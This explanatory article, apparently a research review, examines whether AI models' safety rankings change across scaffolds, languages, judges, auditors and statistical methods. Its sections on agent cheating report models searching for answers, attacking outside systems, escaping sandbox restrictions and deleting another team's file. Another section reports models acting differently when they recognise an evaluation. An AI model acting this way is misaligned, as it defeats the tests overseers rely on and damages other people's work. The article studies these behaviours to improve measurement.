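- The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, not severe harms such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.
- The scaffolds are simple, and the ReAct agent had no web search or other outside tools, so real products may behave differently.
- Each scaffold has its own internal prompts, and the study can't separate their effect from the effect of the scaffold's structure.
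- An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which may help or hurt Opus.
- Opus 4.6 did most of the work of building the test software. Without Opus in the data, map-reduce still lowers safety by 5.6 points.

The scoring program couldn't read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce and counted them as unsafe. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

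### Norwegian public services

A buyer may care more about a particular language and sector than about scaffolds. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use in Norwegian public services. They wrote 36 scenarios about healthcare, language, public administration, and safety and law. In each scenario, an auditor model played the user for five turns and a judge model rated how serious any failure was. They ran every scenario ten times with each model, using a tool they had first checked on models with and without their safety training.

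The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The critical rate is the share of runs that received the worst rating. The table shows Borealis's results minus Gemma's at four model sizes, given in billions of parameters. Borealis does better where the score difference is positive and the critical-rate difference is negative.

| Size | Score, all scenarios | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, language | Critical rate, language |
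|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis is ahead of Gemma overall at every size, although its lead at the smallest size is within the variation between runs. In the language scenarios its lead mostly disappears, and it has more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis has the better average score in language but also more critical failures. A buyer who worries most about rare, severe mistakes could therefore prefer Gemma for language work and Borealis for everything else.

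That choice would rest on very few failures. The published percentages are consistent with eight language scenarios run ten times each, so the three differences in favour of Gemma each amount to two or three failures in 80 runs. Repeated runs of the same scenario are also not independent. The results are good evidence that Borealis's lead narrows in language scenarios, but only weak evidence that the order reverses.

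Gautam and colleagues also compared Gemma 3 with Qwen3.5, a Chinese family of models, on Norwegian and English scenarios. Qwen was safer on average in both languages, but its lead was wider in English, because every Qwen model scored higher in English than in Norwegian and every Gemma model did the opposite. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen led by 23 to 17 in Norwegian and by 68 to 8 in English. At 27 billion, it led by 60 to 44 in Norwegian and by 84 to 22 in English.

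The size of that gap is uncertain for two reasons. The English scenarios weren't translations of the Norwegian ones, and one set tested how well models follow a system prompt, which favoured Qwen by about 75 points. The judge was also a Qwen model, and models can favour their own outputs when judging.

### Domains that are hard for every model

Much of the variation between situations is common to all models. In Contreras's comparison of 20 models, the average share of safe responses was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, where no model scored above 45.5%. A company whose main risk is impersonation would therefore gain little from choosing a different model and would need other protections.

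Based on the study's published statistics, differences between domains account for about 64% of the variation among its 200 scores, one for each model in each domain. Models' overall levels account for about 15%. The remaining 21% combines chance with individual models' strengths and weaknesses in particular domains. Because each score rests on only about 23 prompts, chance would explain roughly 8 of those 21 points, leaving about 13 for model-specific strengths and weaknesses. These therefore seem to matter about as much as overall differences between models, though much less than the domain.

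These strengths and weaknesses can reverse the order of two models even when their averages are far apart. GPT-4.1 averaged 85.5% and Grok 3 averaged 68.7%. But in GPT-4.1's worst domain it scored 31.8%, at least 9 points behind Grok, which never scored below 40.9% in any domain. Here too, the gap may be only two responses out of 22. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software generated the prompts and scored the responses. A human rater agreed with 93% of the 226 scores they checked.

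### Agents that cheat in different ways

Evidence about agents is more limited because most published results give one rate per model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability by having them find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat, such as by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. A model monitored the runs and may have missed some attempts, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

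The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With about 475 runs per model, the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance. The models differed more in how they cheated. GPT models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

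The way a model cheats suggests which deployment conditions might matter, although it is an outcome rather than a deployment situation itself. Cutting off internet access would block searches for solutions, which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted more often than the other models, but it wouldn't stop a model from attacking the machine it runs on. The gap between two models could therefore depend on which ways of cheating a company leaves open. AISI's overall rates don't test this, so they give a reason to check whether models change places but don't show that they do.

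Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested the effect of instructions by giving 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. A strict warning with a list of forbidden actions cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with the added instructions. Each model had only 23 tasks under each set, so an increase may come from one or two runs. Also, the fact that some models cheated more and others less doesn't establish that any two changed places, since that depends on how far apart their rates were to begin with.

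In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on cheating in more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The headline figure in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

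Such averages limit how badly a model can do in any one scenario, and the limit is much tighter for the best model. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios adds up to 20 percentage points, so Astra can't have cheated in more than about 20% of runs in any scenario. An average of 4.1% adds up to just over 100 points, so the two tied Claude models could each have cheated in about 4% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of one scenario and hardly at all in the others. They could therefore be equally safe in all 25 scenarios, or each could be much less safe than the other in a different scenario.

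### How often the order holds

Some studies find the same order in every situation they test. When Kempermann and colleagues scored advice for users with different levels of vulnerability, GPT-5 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 last for every group. Other evidence suggests that a model's tendencies can be stable. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured models' patience when choosing between earlier and later outcomes, and found that 36 versions of the prompt barely changed the results. In another of its tests, models that favoured equality over efficiency also showed more political bias towards the US Democratic Party in separate evaluations. But these tests concern economic choices rather than safety, and rewording a prompt is a much smaller change than moving from chat to work with tools.

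By a rough count from Gringras's overall results, pairs of models change order in nine of 30 comparisons. The five models with complete data form ten pairs, and each pair's order in direct use is compared with its order under each of the three scaffolds. One reversal occurs under ReAct, four with the critic and four under map-reduce. Only one of the nine, DeepSeek and Llama under map-reduce, involves a difference between the models that is larger than sampling error in both configurations. On the sycophancy questions alone, three of the 30 comparisons change order, all under map-reduce. Of these, only the difference between Opus and GPT-5.2 exceeds sampling error in both configurations, and it barely does so in direct use.

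In this study, apparent reversals are fairly common but well-supported ones are rare. Many apparent reversals involve models with nearly equal scores in at least one configuration, where a small error can change their order. But real reversals are also easy to miss, because testers must establish a difference in each of two situations, and most studies have too few cases in each. The true frequency is probably between one in 30 and nine in 30 for scaffolds like these. That range can't be assumed to hold for other conditions, such as language or type of user, without data on them. Published examples are a poor guide to frequency, since researchers have more reason to report a striking reversal than an order that stayed the same.

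A larger lead makes a model more likely to stay ahead in other situations, but doesn't guarantee it. In direct use, Opus scored nearly 12 points above the other four models with complete data, and it stayed ahead of them in every configuration. On the sycophancy questions, however, it led Mistral by 16.8 points in direct use and trailed it by 1.2 points under map-reduce. Leads in direct use carried over fairly well to scaffolds that kept the question intact, but much less well to map-reduce, which broke it up.

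## Whether a difference comes from the model or from the test

A measured harm rate depends on the prompts, the judge and the scoring rule, as well as the model being tested. In conversation tests, it also depends on the auditor, the model that plays the user. If any part of the test changes between situations, two models can appear to switch ranks even though their relative safety hasn't changed.

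Prompts can change meaning when testers move them to another language or country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages. One Cantonese prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Reviewers assessed the answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a copyright violation. A scoring rule that still counted helping with the request as harmful would have penalized the more helpful model.

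Scoring rules also differ between situations. Anthropic scored longer conversations about self-harm on criteria that it didn't use in its single-message tests. In Gringras's study, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers changed which model ranked first on sycophancy.

### A judge that misses half the harm in one language

Suppose a judge catches every harmful response in English but only half of them in Swahili, and never marks a harmless response as harmful. Here are invented rates for two models:

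| | Harm rate of A | Harm rate of B | Safety difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, true and measured | 2% | 5% | −3 points |
| Swahili, true | 12% | 8% | +4 points |
| Swahili, judge misses half for both models | 6% | 4% | +2 points |
| Swahili, judge misses half for A only | 6% | 8% | −2 points |

A fails in 12% of Swahili uses and B in 8%, but the judge misses half of A's failures and so measures only 6%. If it also misses half of B's, B still looks safer in Swahili, but its lead shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2. The average ranking flips, however. With equal use of both languages, the true rates are 7.0% for A and 6.5% for B, while the measured rates are 4.0% and 4.5%. If the judge misses only A's failures, A looks safer in both languages, which hides B's real advantage in Swahili. The same kind of error can also create a false reversal. If A's true Swahili rate were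 6% and the judge missed half of B's failures but none of A's, the measured rates would be 6% for A and 4% for B, so B would look safer in Swahili even though A was safer in both languages.

To see when this happens, let $r_s$ be the probability that the judge marks a harmful response as harmful in situation $s$, and $f_s$ the probability that it marks a harmless one as harmful. The measured rate for model A is

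$$m_{A,s}=r_s\,h_{A,s}+f_s\,(1-h_{A,s})$$

If the judge has the same $r_s$ and $f_s$ for both models, the measured safety difference is

$$m_{A,s}-m_{B,s}=(r_s-f_s)(h_{A,s}-h_{B,s})$$

The constant part of the error, $f_s$, cancels when one model's measured rate is subtracted from the other's, leaving the true difference multiplied by $r_s-f_s$. As long as that factor is positive, the measured order of the models is right apart from sampling error. A judge that is worse in Swahili than in English, but equally bad for both models, can therefore make a safety difference seem to change in size between the languages. It can't make the less safe model look safer unless its errors also differ between the models.

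A judge's errors could plausibly favor one model over another. Vij and colleagues had people check the judge's labels, and the people disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The most common reason was that a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, which the judge often accepted. This error would help a model that often opens with warnings more than a blunter one. By the human labels, the two models gave acceptable responses 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, a gap of 11.4 points, which is smaller than the disagreement in Japanese. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the bias may be smaller than the disagreement, but there is enough disagreement to hide a gap of that size.

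Two judges can also agree in one language and disagree in another. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the same answers from a small Llama model, about 315 in each language. In English, GPT-4o marked 9 answers as unsafe and Claude marked 8, but in Korean, GPT-4o marked 34 and Claude marked 49.

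### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A claim that one system is safer than another concerns how often attacks would succeed across a whole population of attacks. The rate from a test is only an estimate of that.
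2. The two quantities being estimated must be comparable, with the same kinds of attack goal, the same definition of success and the same way of counting attempts. The paper calls this conceptual coherence.
3. Each test must also measure its quantity validly. The prompts must really ask for something harmful, and the judge's verdicts must match the definition of success.
4. Published comparisons often lack comparable quantities, valid measurements or both.
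5. Those comparisons are therefore poor evidence about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

The way attempts are counted can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack's rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the older one's on a single response. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a Llama 2 model harmful prompts with no attack added, 50 times each. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the prompts, not far below the 88% another study had reported for the best of 17 attacks, though the two studies' judges were not identical.

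The number of attempts per prompt can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose one model always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the second model is safer, with a failure rate of 1% against 5%. With 50 attempts, the first model still fails on 5% of prompts, but the second fails at least once on 39%. If a tester allows one attempt in chats and 50 in tool tasks, a difference that appears to come from tools may come from the extra attempts.

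The paper illustrates invalid prompts with ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set. Only one clearly broke the usage policy the set was meant to reflect. Seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look less safe than the other. The paper describes two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The paper also cites a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked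 automated judges against 6,642 human labels and also found that their accuracy varied with the model being judged.

One objection is that ranking models doesn't require a valid measurement of each model's rate. Chouldechova and colleagues present comparability and validity as together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. But a judge that errs equally on both models ranks them correctly even when both measured rates are wrong, as the formula above shows. In some comparisons, changing the judge doesn't change the direction of the difference. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared models' answers when they were told to write in English with their answers when they were told to write in the language of a web page. GPT-4o judged 50.3% of the English-instruction answers and 57.4% of the page-language answers harmful. For GPT-5.5, the figures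 were 48.7% and 54.1%. Both judges found a higher harmful rate under the page-language instruction for Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and a lower one for Swahili. This supports the objection for comparisons between instructions given to the same models, but less strongly for comparisons between models, whose styles of answer differ more.

Another reply is that testers can correct a judge's errors instead of abandoning the comparison. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of responses that people have also labelled, and then solve for the true rate. In the notation used here,

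$$h_{A,s}=\frac{m_{A,s}-f_s}{r_s-f_s}$$

For A in Swahili this gives $(6\%-0)/(0.5-0)=12\%$, which is correct. Human labels are the main cost. One of the paper's examples needs about 200 labelled responses to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points, however many responses the judge scores. A 10-point interval is much too wide for harm rates of a few percent.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between models and the tester uses one set for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates widened this false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. A method that used separate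 human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points.

The equivalent of $r-f$ in this test was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma under the two judges, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 is no better than chance. Fiedler recommends that testers report this figure for each model, along with the difference between models and its interval. The test measured correctness, so the errors may differ in size when judges score safety, but the same arithmetic applies. A buyer who compares models in five languages would need human labels for each model in each language.

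The rule about comparable quantities applies to the two models within each deployment situation, so comparing by situation doesn't break it, even though English chats and Swahili chats are different populations. A tester can use different prompts in English and Swahili, provided both models get the same ones in each language.

### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Most benchmarks come with their own prompts and their own scorer, so a disagreement between two benchmarks could come from either. To separate the two, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks and scored the answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers, for 25 combinations. A scorer means the judge together with its instructions, scale and threshold. The 13 open models tested were four ordinary chat models, three with their refusals removed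 and six that developers had trained further, for instance for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers.

Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread (the median standard deviation) was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because the sample is small. In the most extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between about 12% and 45% as unsafe on the same prompts.

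Much of that spread would not distort a comparison between models, because a scorer that is stricter with every model leaves their order unchanged. Rankings are therefore a better guide here. Under every scorer except ForbiddenQuestions, which rated nearly everything unsafe, Gemma 2 was among the three safest models and two of the models without refusals were among the four least safe. Positions in the middle of the ranking varied much more. One model trained for finance moved across nine positions, and a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. Buyers choosing between specialised models often compare models like these.

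Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately within each harm category and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings correlated:

| Harm category | Correlation between benchmarks for this category | Correlation with other categories in the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
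| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A second benchmark would rank the models similarly on fraud but could easily rank them differently on privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking was closer to its own rankings for other harms than to another benchmark's privacy ranking. The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as a general explanation of how a data breach exposes people. Some counted any substantive explanation as unsafe, while others did so only if it included usable steps.

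The category analysis is exploratory. The benchmarks use the same category labels, but the prompts under a label may test different things, so some of the disagreement on privacy may reflect a real difference in what the models were asked. Whatever the cause, if one model looks safer on privacy in a chat benchmark and another looks safer in a different benchmark for tool work, the change of benchmark alone could explain the result.

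### Checking a test without labelled answers

A buyer working in an unusual language or sector may have no labelled answers to check a test against. Gautam and colleagues had this problem with SimpleAudit, the tool they used to compare Borealis and Gemma in Norwegian. They checked whether its scores reflect a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the model under test, and stay stable when the test is repeated.

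The known difference was between Qwen models of three sizes and versions of the same models altered internally to remove their refusals. Every model went through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times. With the largest local model (122 billion parameters) as both judge and auditor, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered one 98% to 100% of the time, depending on size. Across the other reliable pairings of judge and auditor, the figure was at least 89%. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because removing refusals makes a far bigger difference than a buyer will usually find between two candidates.

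Next, they varied the model under test (the target), the auditor and the judge, and estimated how much each contributed to the variation in scores. They used partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no factor explains. The denominator differs between factors, so the values in a column don't add up to 1.

| | All targets | Only targets with refusals intact | All targets, with GPT-5 added as judge and auditor |
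|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The target always matters most, but the judge and auditor also matter a lot. When only the ordinary models are included, which is closer to the choice a buyer faces, the target leads the auditor by so little that their 95% intervals just overlap.

The stability check understates how much ten-run scores vary. Gautam and colleagues measured how far the average of fewer runs lay from the average of all ten. For ordinary models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, on a scale of 0 to 100, and they conclude that ten runs give a score stable to within about a point. But the last gap is small because the two averages share nine runs. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. If the runs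 are independent, a ten-run score for one scenario would typically lie nearly 3 points from its long-run value. Averaging over many scenarios reduces this variation, so it can't explain the 14-point overall gap between Borealis and Gemma at 4 billion parameters, but it could explain a gap of a few points in a single scenario.

### Why an auditor's effect does not cancel

A judge reads a conversation that has already taken place. If it marks every model 10 points too low, models that deserve 70 and 50 get 60 and 40, and the difference is still 20. Gautam and colleagues found that capable judges mostly disagreed by one step on a five-step severity scale and rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical. They conclude that much of a judge's effect on scores cancels out when models are compared, though they did not measure how much.

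Weak judges, however, can differ widely from GPT-5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a low severity or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high. The two largest local judges did so for about 10% of those cases, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it rated them again.

An auditor takes part in the conversation, so it changes what the model does. One model may refuse a first request and give in to the third, while another holds out. An auditor that asks only once gives them the same score, and one that persists reveals the difference. Both results are accurate records of what happened, so no subtraction can remove the auditor's effect. Three invented auditors show what happens as the pressure grows, with higher scores being safer:

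| | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak auditor | 95 | 94 | +1 |
| Matched auditor | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Very strong auditor | 6 | 5 | +1 |

A very strong auditor makes both models fail almost every time, which leaves little room for a difference because scores can't go below zero. This happened in SimpleAudit when GPT-5 was the auditor, and the ordinary models' scores bunched near the bottom. Even the smaller step from a 35-billion-parameter auditor to a 122-billion one had an effect. With the 35-billion judge and the smallest target, it lowered the chance that an ordinary run outscored an altered one from 97% to 89%. In Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" and advises matching the auditor to the ability of the models being compared.

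An auditor may also be more persuasive in English than in Norwegian. It would then put more pressure on both models in English, which alone could widen or narrow the difference in safety between them. Repeating the comparison with a second auditor would show whether the models' ranking depends on the choice of auditor.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Even with a perfect judge and a well-matched auditor, a test can give misleading results if models recognise it as a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied this by giving models the same 20 tasks under three descriptions: part of an internal safety evaluation, sent by a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. They wrote each task in two wordings and sampled seven answers for each combination of task, wording and description, giving 840 answers per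 model. The judge did not see the descriptions.

OLMo-3-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B changed in opposite directions when told they were in an evaluation rather than talking to a live user. OLMo helped with the harmful task in 3.6% of answers under the evaluation description and 7.1% under the live one, while Llama helped 17.5 percentage points more often under the evaluation description. Switching from the live description to the evaluation one therefore shifted the safety difference between the two models by about 21 points in OLMo's favour. Mistral Small, Phi-3.5-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama also refused less under the evaluation description. OLMo refused slightly more, but chance could explain the increase.

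This is a pilot, and one task supplied 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. The contrast between models also depends on the judge. The main judge assessed whether the model had helped with the harmful task. A second judge, Llama Guard, assessed whether the answer contained unsafe material. With Llama Guard's labels, OLMo's result had the same direction, but only Llama-3.1-8B still differed significantly from OLMo.

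In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, by contrast, all four models refused harmful requests more often when a note said that the conversation was a scored safety test. The requests were in English and five Indian languages, and refusals rose in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. A note saying only that responses were logged to improve the service raised refusals by 2.5 points overall. Without a note, the models refused less often in the Indian languages than in English. The safety-test note closed that gap, so a test that the models recognised would have hidden it.

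Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in each model's harm rate when a request looks like a test. The safety difference in the test is then

$$d_{\text{test}}=d_{\text{use}}+(\delta_A-\delta_B)$$

If both models become more careful by the same amount when they recognise a test, the test understates each model's harm rate but gives the right difference between them. If they react differently, the comparison is wrong by the difference in their reactions, and more test cases of the same kind won't correct this. The error can also vary between situations. A one-line request from a well-known benchmark may be easier to recognise as a test than a long task in a realistic office system, so the ranking of two models could reverse from one situation to the other.

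Both studies told the models they were being tested, which most tests don't do, so the effects may be smaller in practice. A tester can check for this problem by giving both models the same cases twice, described once as a test and once as live use. If the safety difference between the models changes, the live version is the better guide to real use. Continuing real conversations, as Anthropic did with its newer Claude models, should give the models fewer signs that they are being tested.

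## Statistical tests for differences that depend on the situation

A tester who trusts the prompts and the judge still has to separate real differences from sampling error. Testers usually do this with a significance test, which starts from a claim that the data might rule out, called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from that claim as the observed data, if the claim and the test's other assumptions are true. By convention, testers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05.

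A tester comparing two models across several situations can choose among four null hypotheses. Let $d_s$ be the difference in safety between the models in situation $s$, and let $w_s$ be that situation's share of use.

| Null hypothesis | In symbols | Kind of test | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages | $\sum_s w_s d_s=0$ | Test of the average | One model is safer overall for this deployment mix |
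| Equality in every situation | $d_s=0$ for every $s$ | Joint test | The models differ in at least one situation |
| Constant difference | $d_1=d_2=\dots=d_k$ | Interaction test | The gap depends on the situation |
| No reversal | every $d_s\ge0$, or every $d_s\le0$ | Reversal test | Each model is safer somewhere |

The differences between models A and B are −2 points in chats and +2 in tool work, so their averages are equal when both uses are equally common. The other three hypotheses are false for these models. If A instead led by 2 points in chats and 6 in tool work, only "no reversal" would be true.

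The hypotheses are also linked. If two models have the same true average safety but differ in a situation that gets any use, the difference must reverse in some other situation, because only an opposite difference can cancel the first.

### Significant in one situation but not in another

Many people skip the interaction test. They test each situation separately and conclude that the situation matters if the difference is significant in one but not the other. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 chats and the same 1,000 tool tasks, and never both cause harm on the same case. A causes harm in 10 chats and B in 30 (p = 0.002). A causes harm in 20 tool tasks and B in 30 (p = 0.16). These results don't show that A is safer only in chats, because neither test compares the gap between the models in chats with the gap in tool tasks.

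Model A leads in both situations, by 2 points in chats and 1 point in tool work. To learn whether its lead depends on the situation, the tester has to compare the two leads. They differ by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.95 points, so p is 0.29. These data are compatible with an equal lead in both situations.

One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant (Gelman and Stern, 2006, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*). This can happen even when the p-values are far apart, as a post on Gelman's blog stresses (*It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, 2019). Suppose two independent experiments have equal standard errors and p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most readers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence. The estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard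 errors from zero, so they differ by 1.5 standard errors. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, points out that this difference has a standard error of 1.4 on the same scale, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

Separate tests can also miss a real interaction. Suppose A is 1.5 standard errors safer in chats and B is 1.5 standard errors safer in tool work. Neither result is significant (p = 0.13 for each). But the two estimates are 3 standard errors apart, and the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of each estimate. The difference is therefore 2.1 of its own standard errors, so the interaction is significant (p = 0.03).

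Medical researchers have made the same mistake with subgroups of patients. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* recommends reporting a confidence interval for each subgroup and testing the interaction directly.

### Tests for a few known situations

McNemar's test compares two models on shared cases within one situation. Cases on which both models cause harm, or neither does, contribute nothing to the difference between them, so the test uses only the rest. Let $b$ be the number of cases where only A causes harm and $c$ the number where only B does. If the models are equally safe, each of these cases is as likely to count against A as against B, and

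$$M=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. (A chi-squared distribution describes a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, and its degrees of freedom are the number of squares in the sum.) A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When $b+c$ is small, a tester should calculate the exact probability instead, as for a run of coin tosses.

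In the running example, A causes harm in 10 of 1,000 chats and B in 30. If they never fail on the same chat, $M=(10-30)^2/40=10$ and p is 0.0016. If B also fails on all 10 chats where A fails, the models differ only on the 20 chats where B alone fails, so $M=(0-20)^2/20=20$. The rest of this section assumes that the models never fail on the same case, which makes a difference harder to detect.

The statistic for tool work is also 10, but with the models' positions reversed. Since the two sets of cases are independent, the tester can add the two statistics to test whether the models are equal in every situation. The sum is 20 on two degrees of freedom, well above the 5.99 needed for significance, and p is about 0.00005. If the tester instead pools all 2,000 cases before testing, each model fails 40 cases that the other passes, so $M=0$.

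An interaction test compares the estimated differences $\hat d_s$ with one another instead of with zero. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, give the standard form,

$$Q=\sum_{s=1}^{k}\frac{(\hat d_s-\bar d)^2}{\mathrm{se}_s^2}$$

where $\mathrm{se}_s$ is the standard error in situation $s$ and $\bar d$ is an average of the differences that gives more weight to the precise ones. If the true difference is constant, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. A and B have differences of −2 and +2 points, each with a standard error of 0.63, so $Q$ is about 20.2 on one degree of freedom.

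This formula assumes that estimates from different situations are independent. They aren't when the tester uses the same questions in every situation, as Gringras did with scaffolds. With two situations, the tester can instead calculate, for each question, how much the difference between the models changes from one situation to the other, and then test whether the average change is zero.

#### The model-by-situation term in a logistic regression

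Logistic regression is the most common way to test an interaction when each result is a yes or a no. It models the logarithm of the odds of harm, where the odds are $h/(1-h)$ for a harm rate $h$:

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h}=\alpha+\beta\,a+\gamma\,t+\delta\,a\,t$$

Here $a$ is 1 for responses from model A and 0 for B, and $t$ is 1 for tool tasks and 0 for chats. A's odds of harm are $e^{\beta}$ times B's in chats and $e^{\beta+\delta}$ times B's in tool tasks. The last term, which multiplies model by situation, is therefore the interaction, and the null hypothesis is $\delta=0$.

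A's odds are 0.33 times B's in chats and 3.06 times B's in tool work. The second ratio is 9.4 times the first, with a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 26, so the interaction is clearly significant. That interval assumes all responses are independent. When both models respond to the same cases, the tester should either group the two responses to each case when computing standard errors or use conditional logistic regression, which uses the same cases as McNemar's test. Here, conditional regression gives almost the same ratio, 9.

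A logistic regression can include language, number of turns and other features at once, which helps when these tend to occur together. But its null hypothesis is a constant ratio of odds, not a constant difference in percentage points, and tests of these two hypotheses can disagree. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) shows how the result can depend on the measure, using a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, scans cut the share who had any hip treatment from 97% to 68%. Among those with moderate suspicion, the share fell from 32% to 28%. An interaction test on the ratios of these percentages gave p = 0.14, while tests on the differences in points and on the odds ratios both gave p below 0.001.

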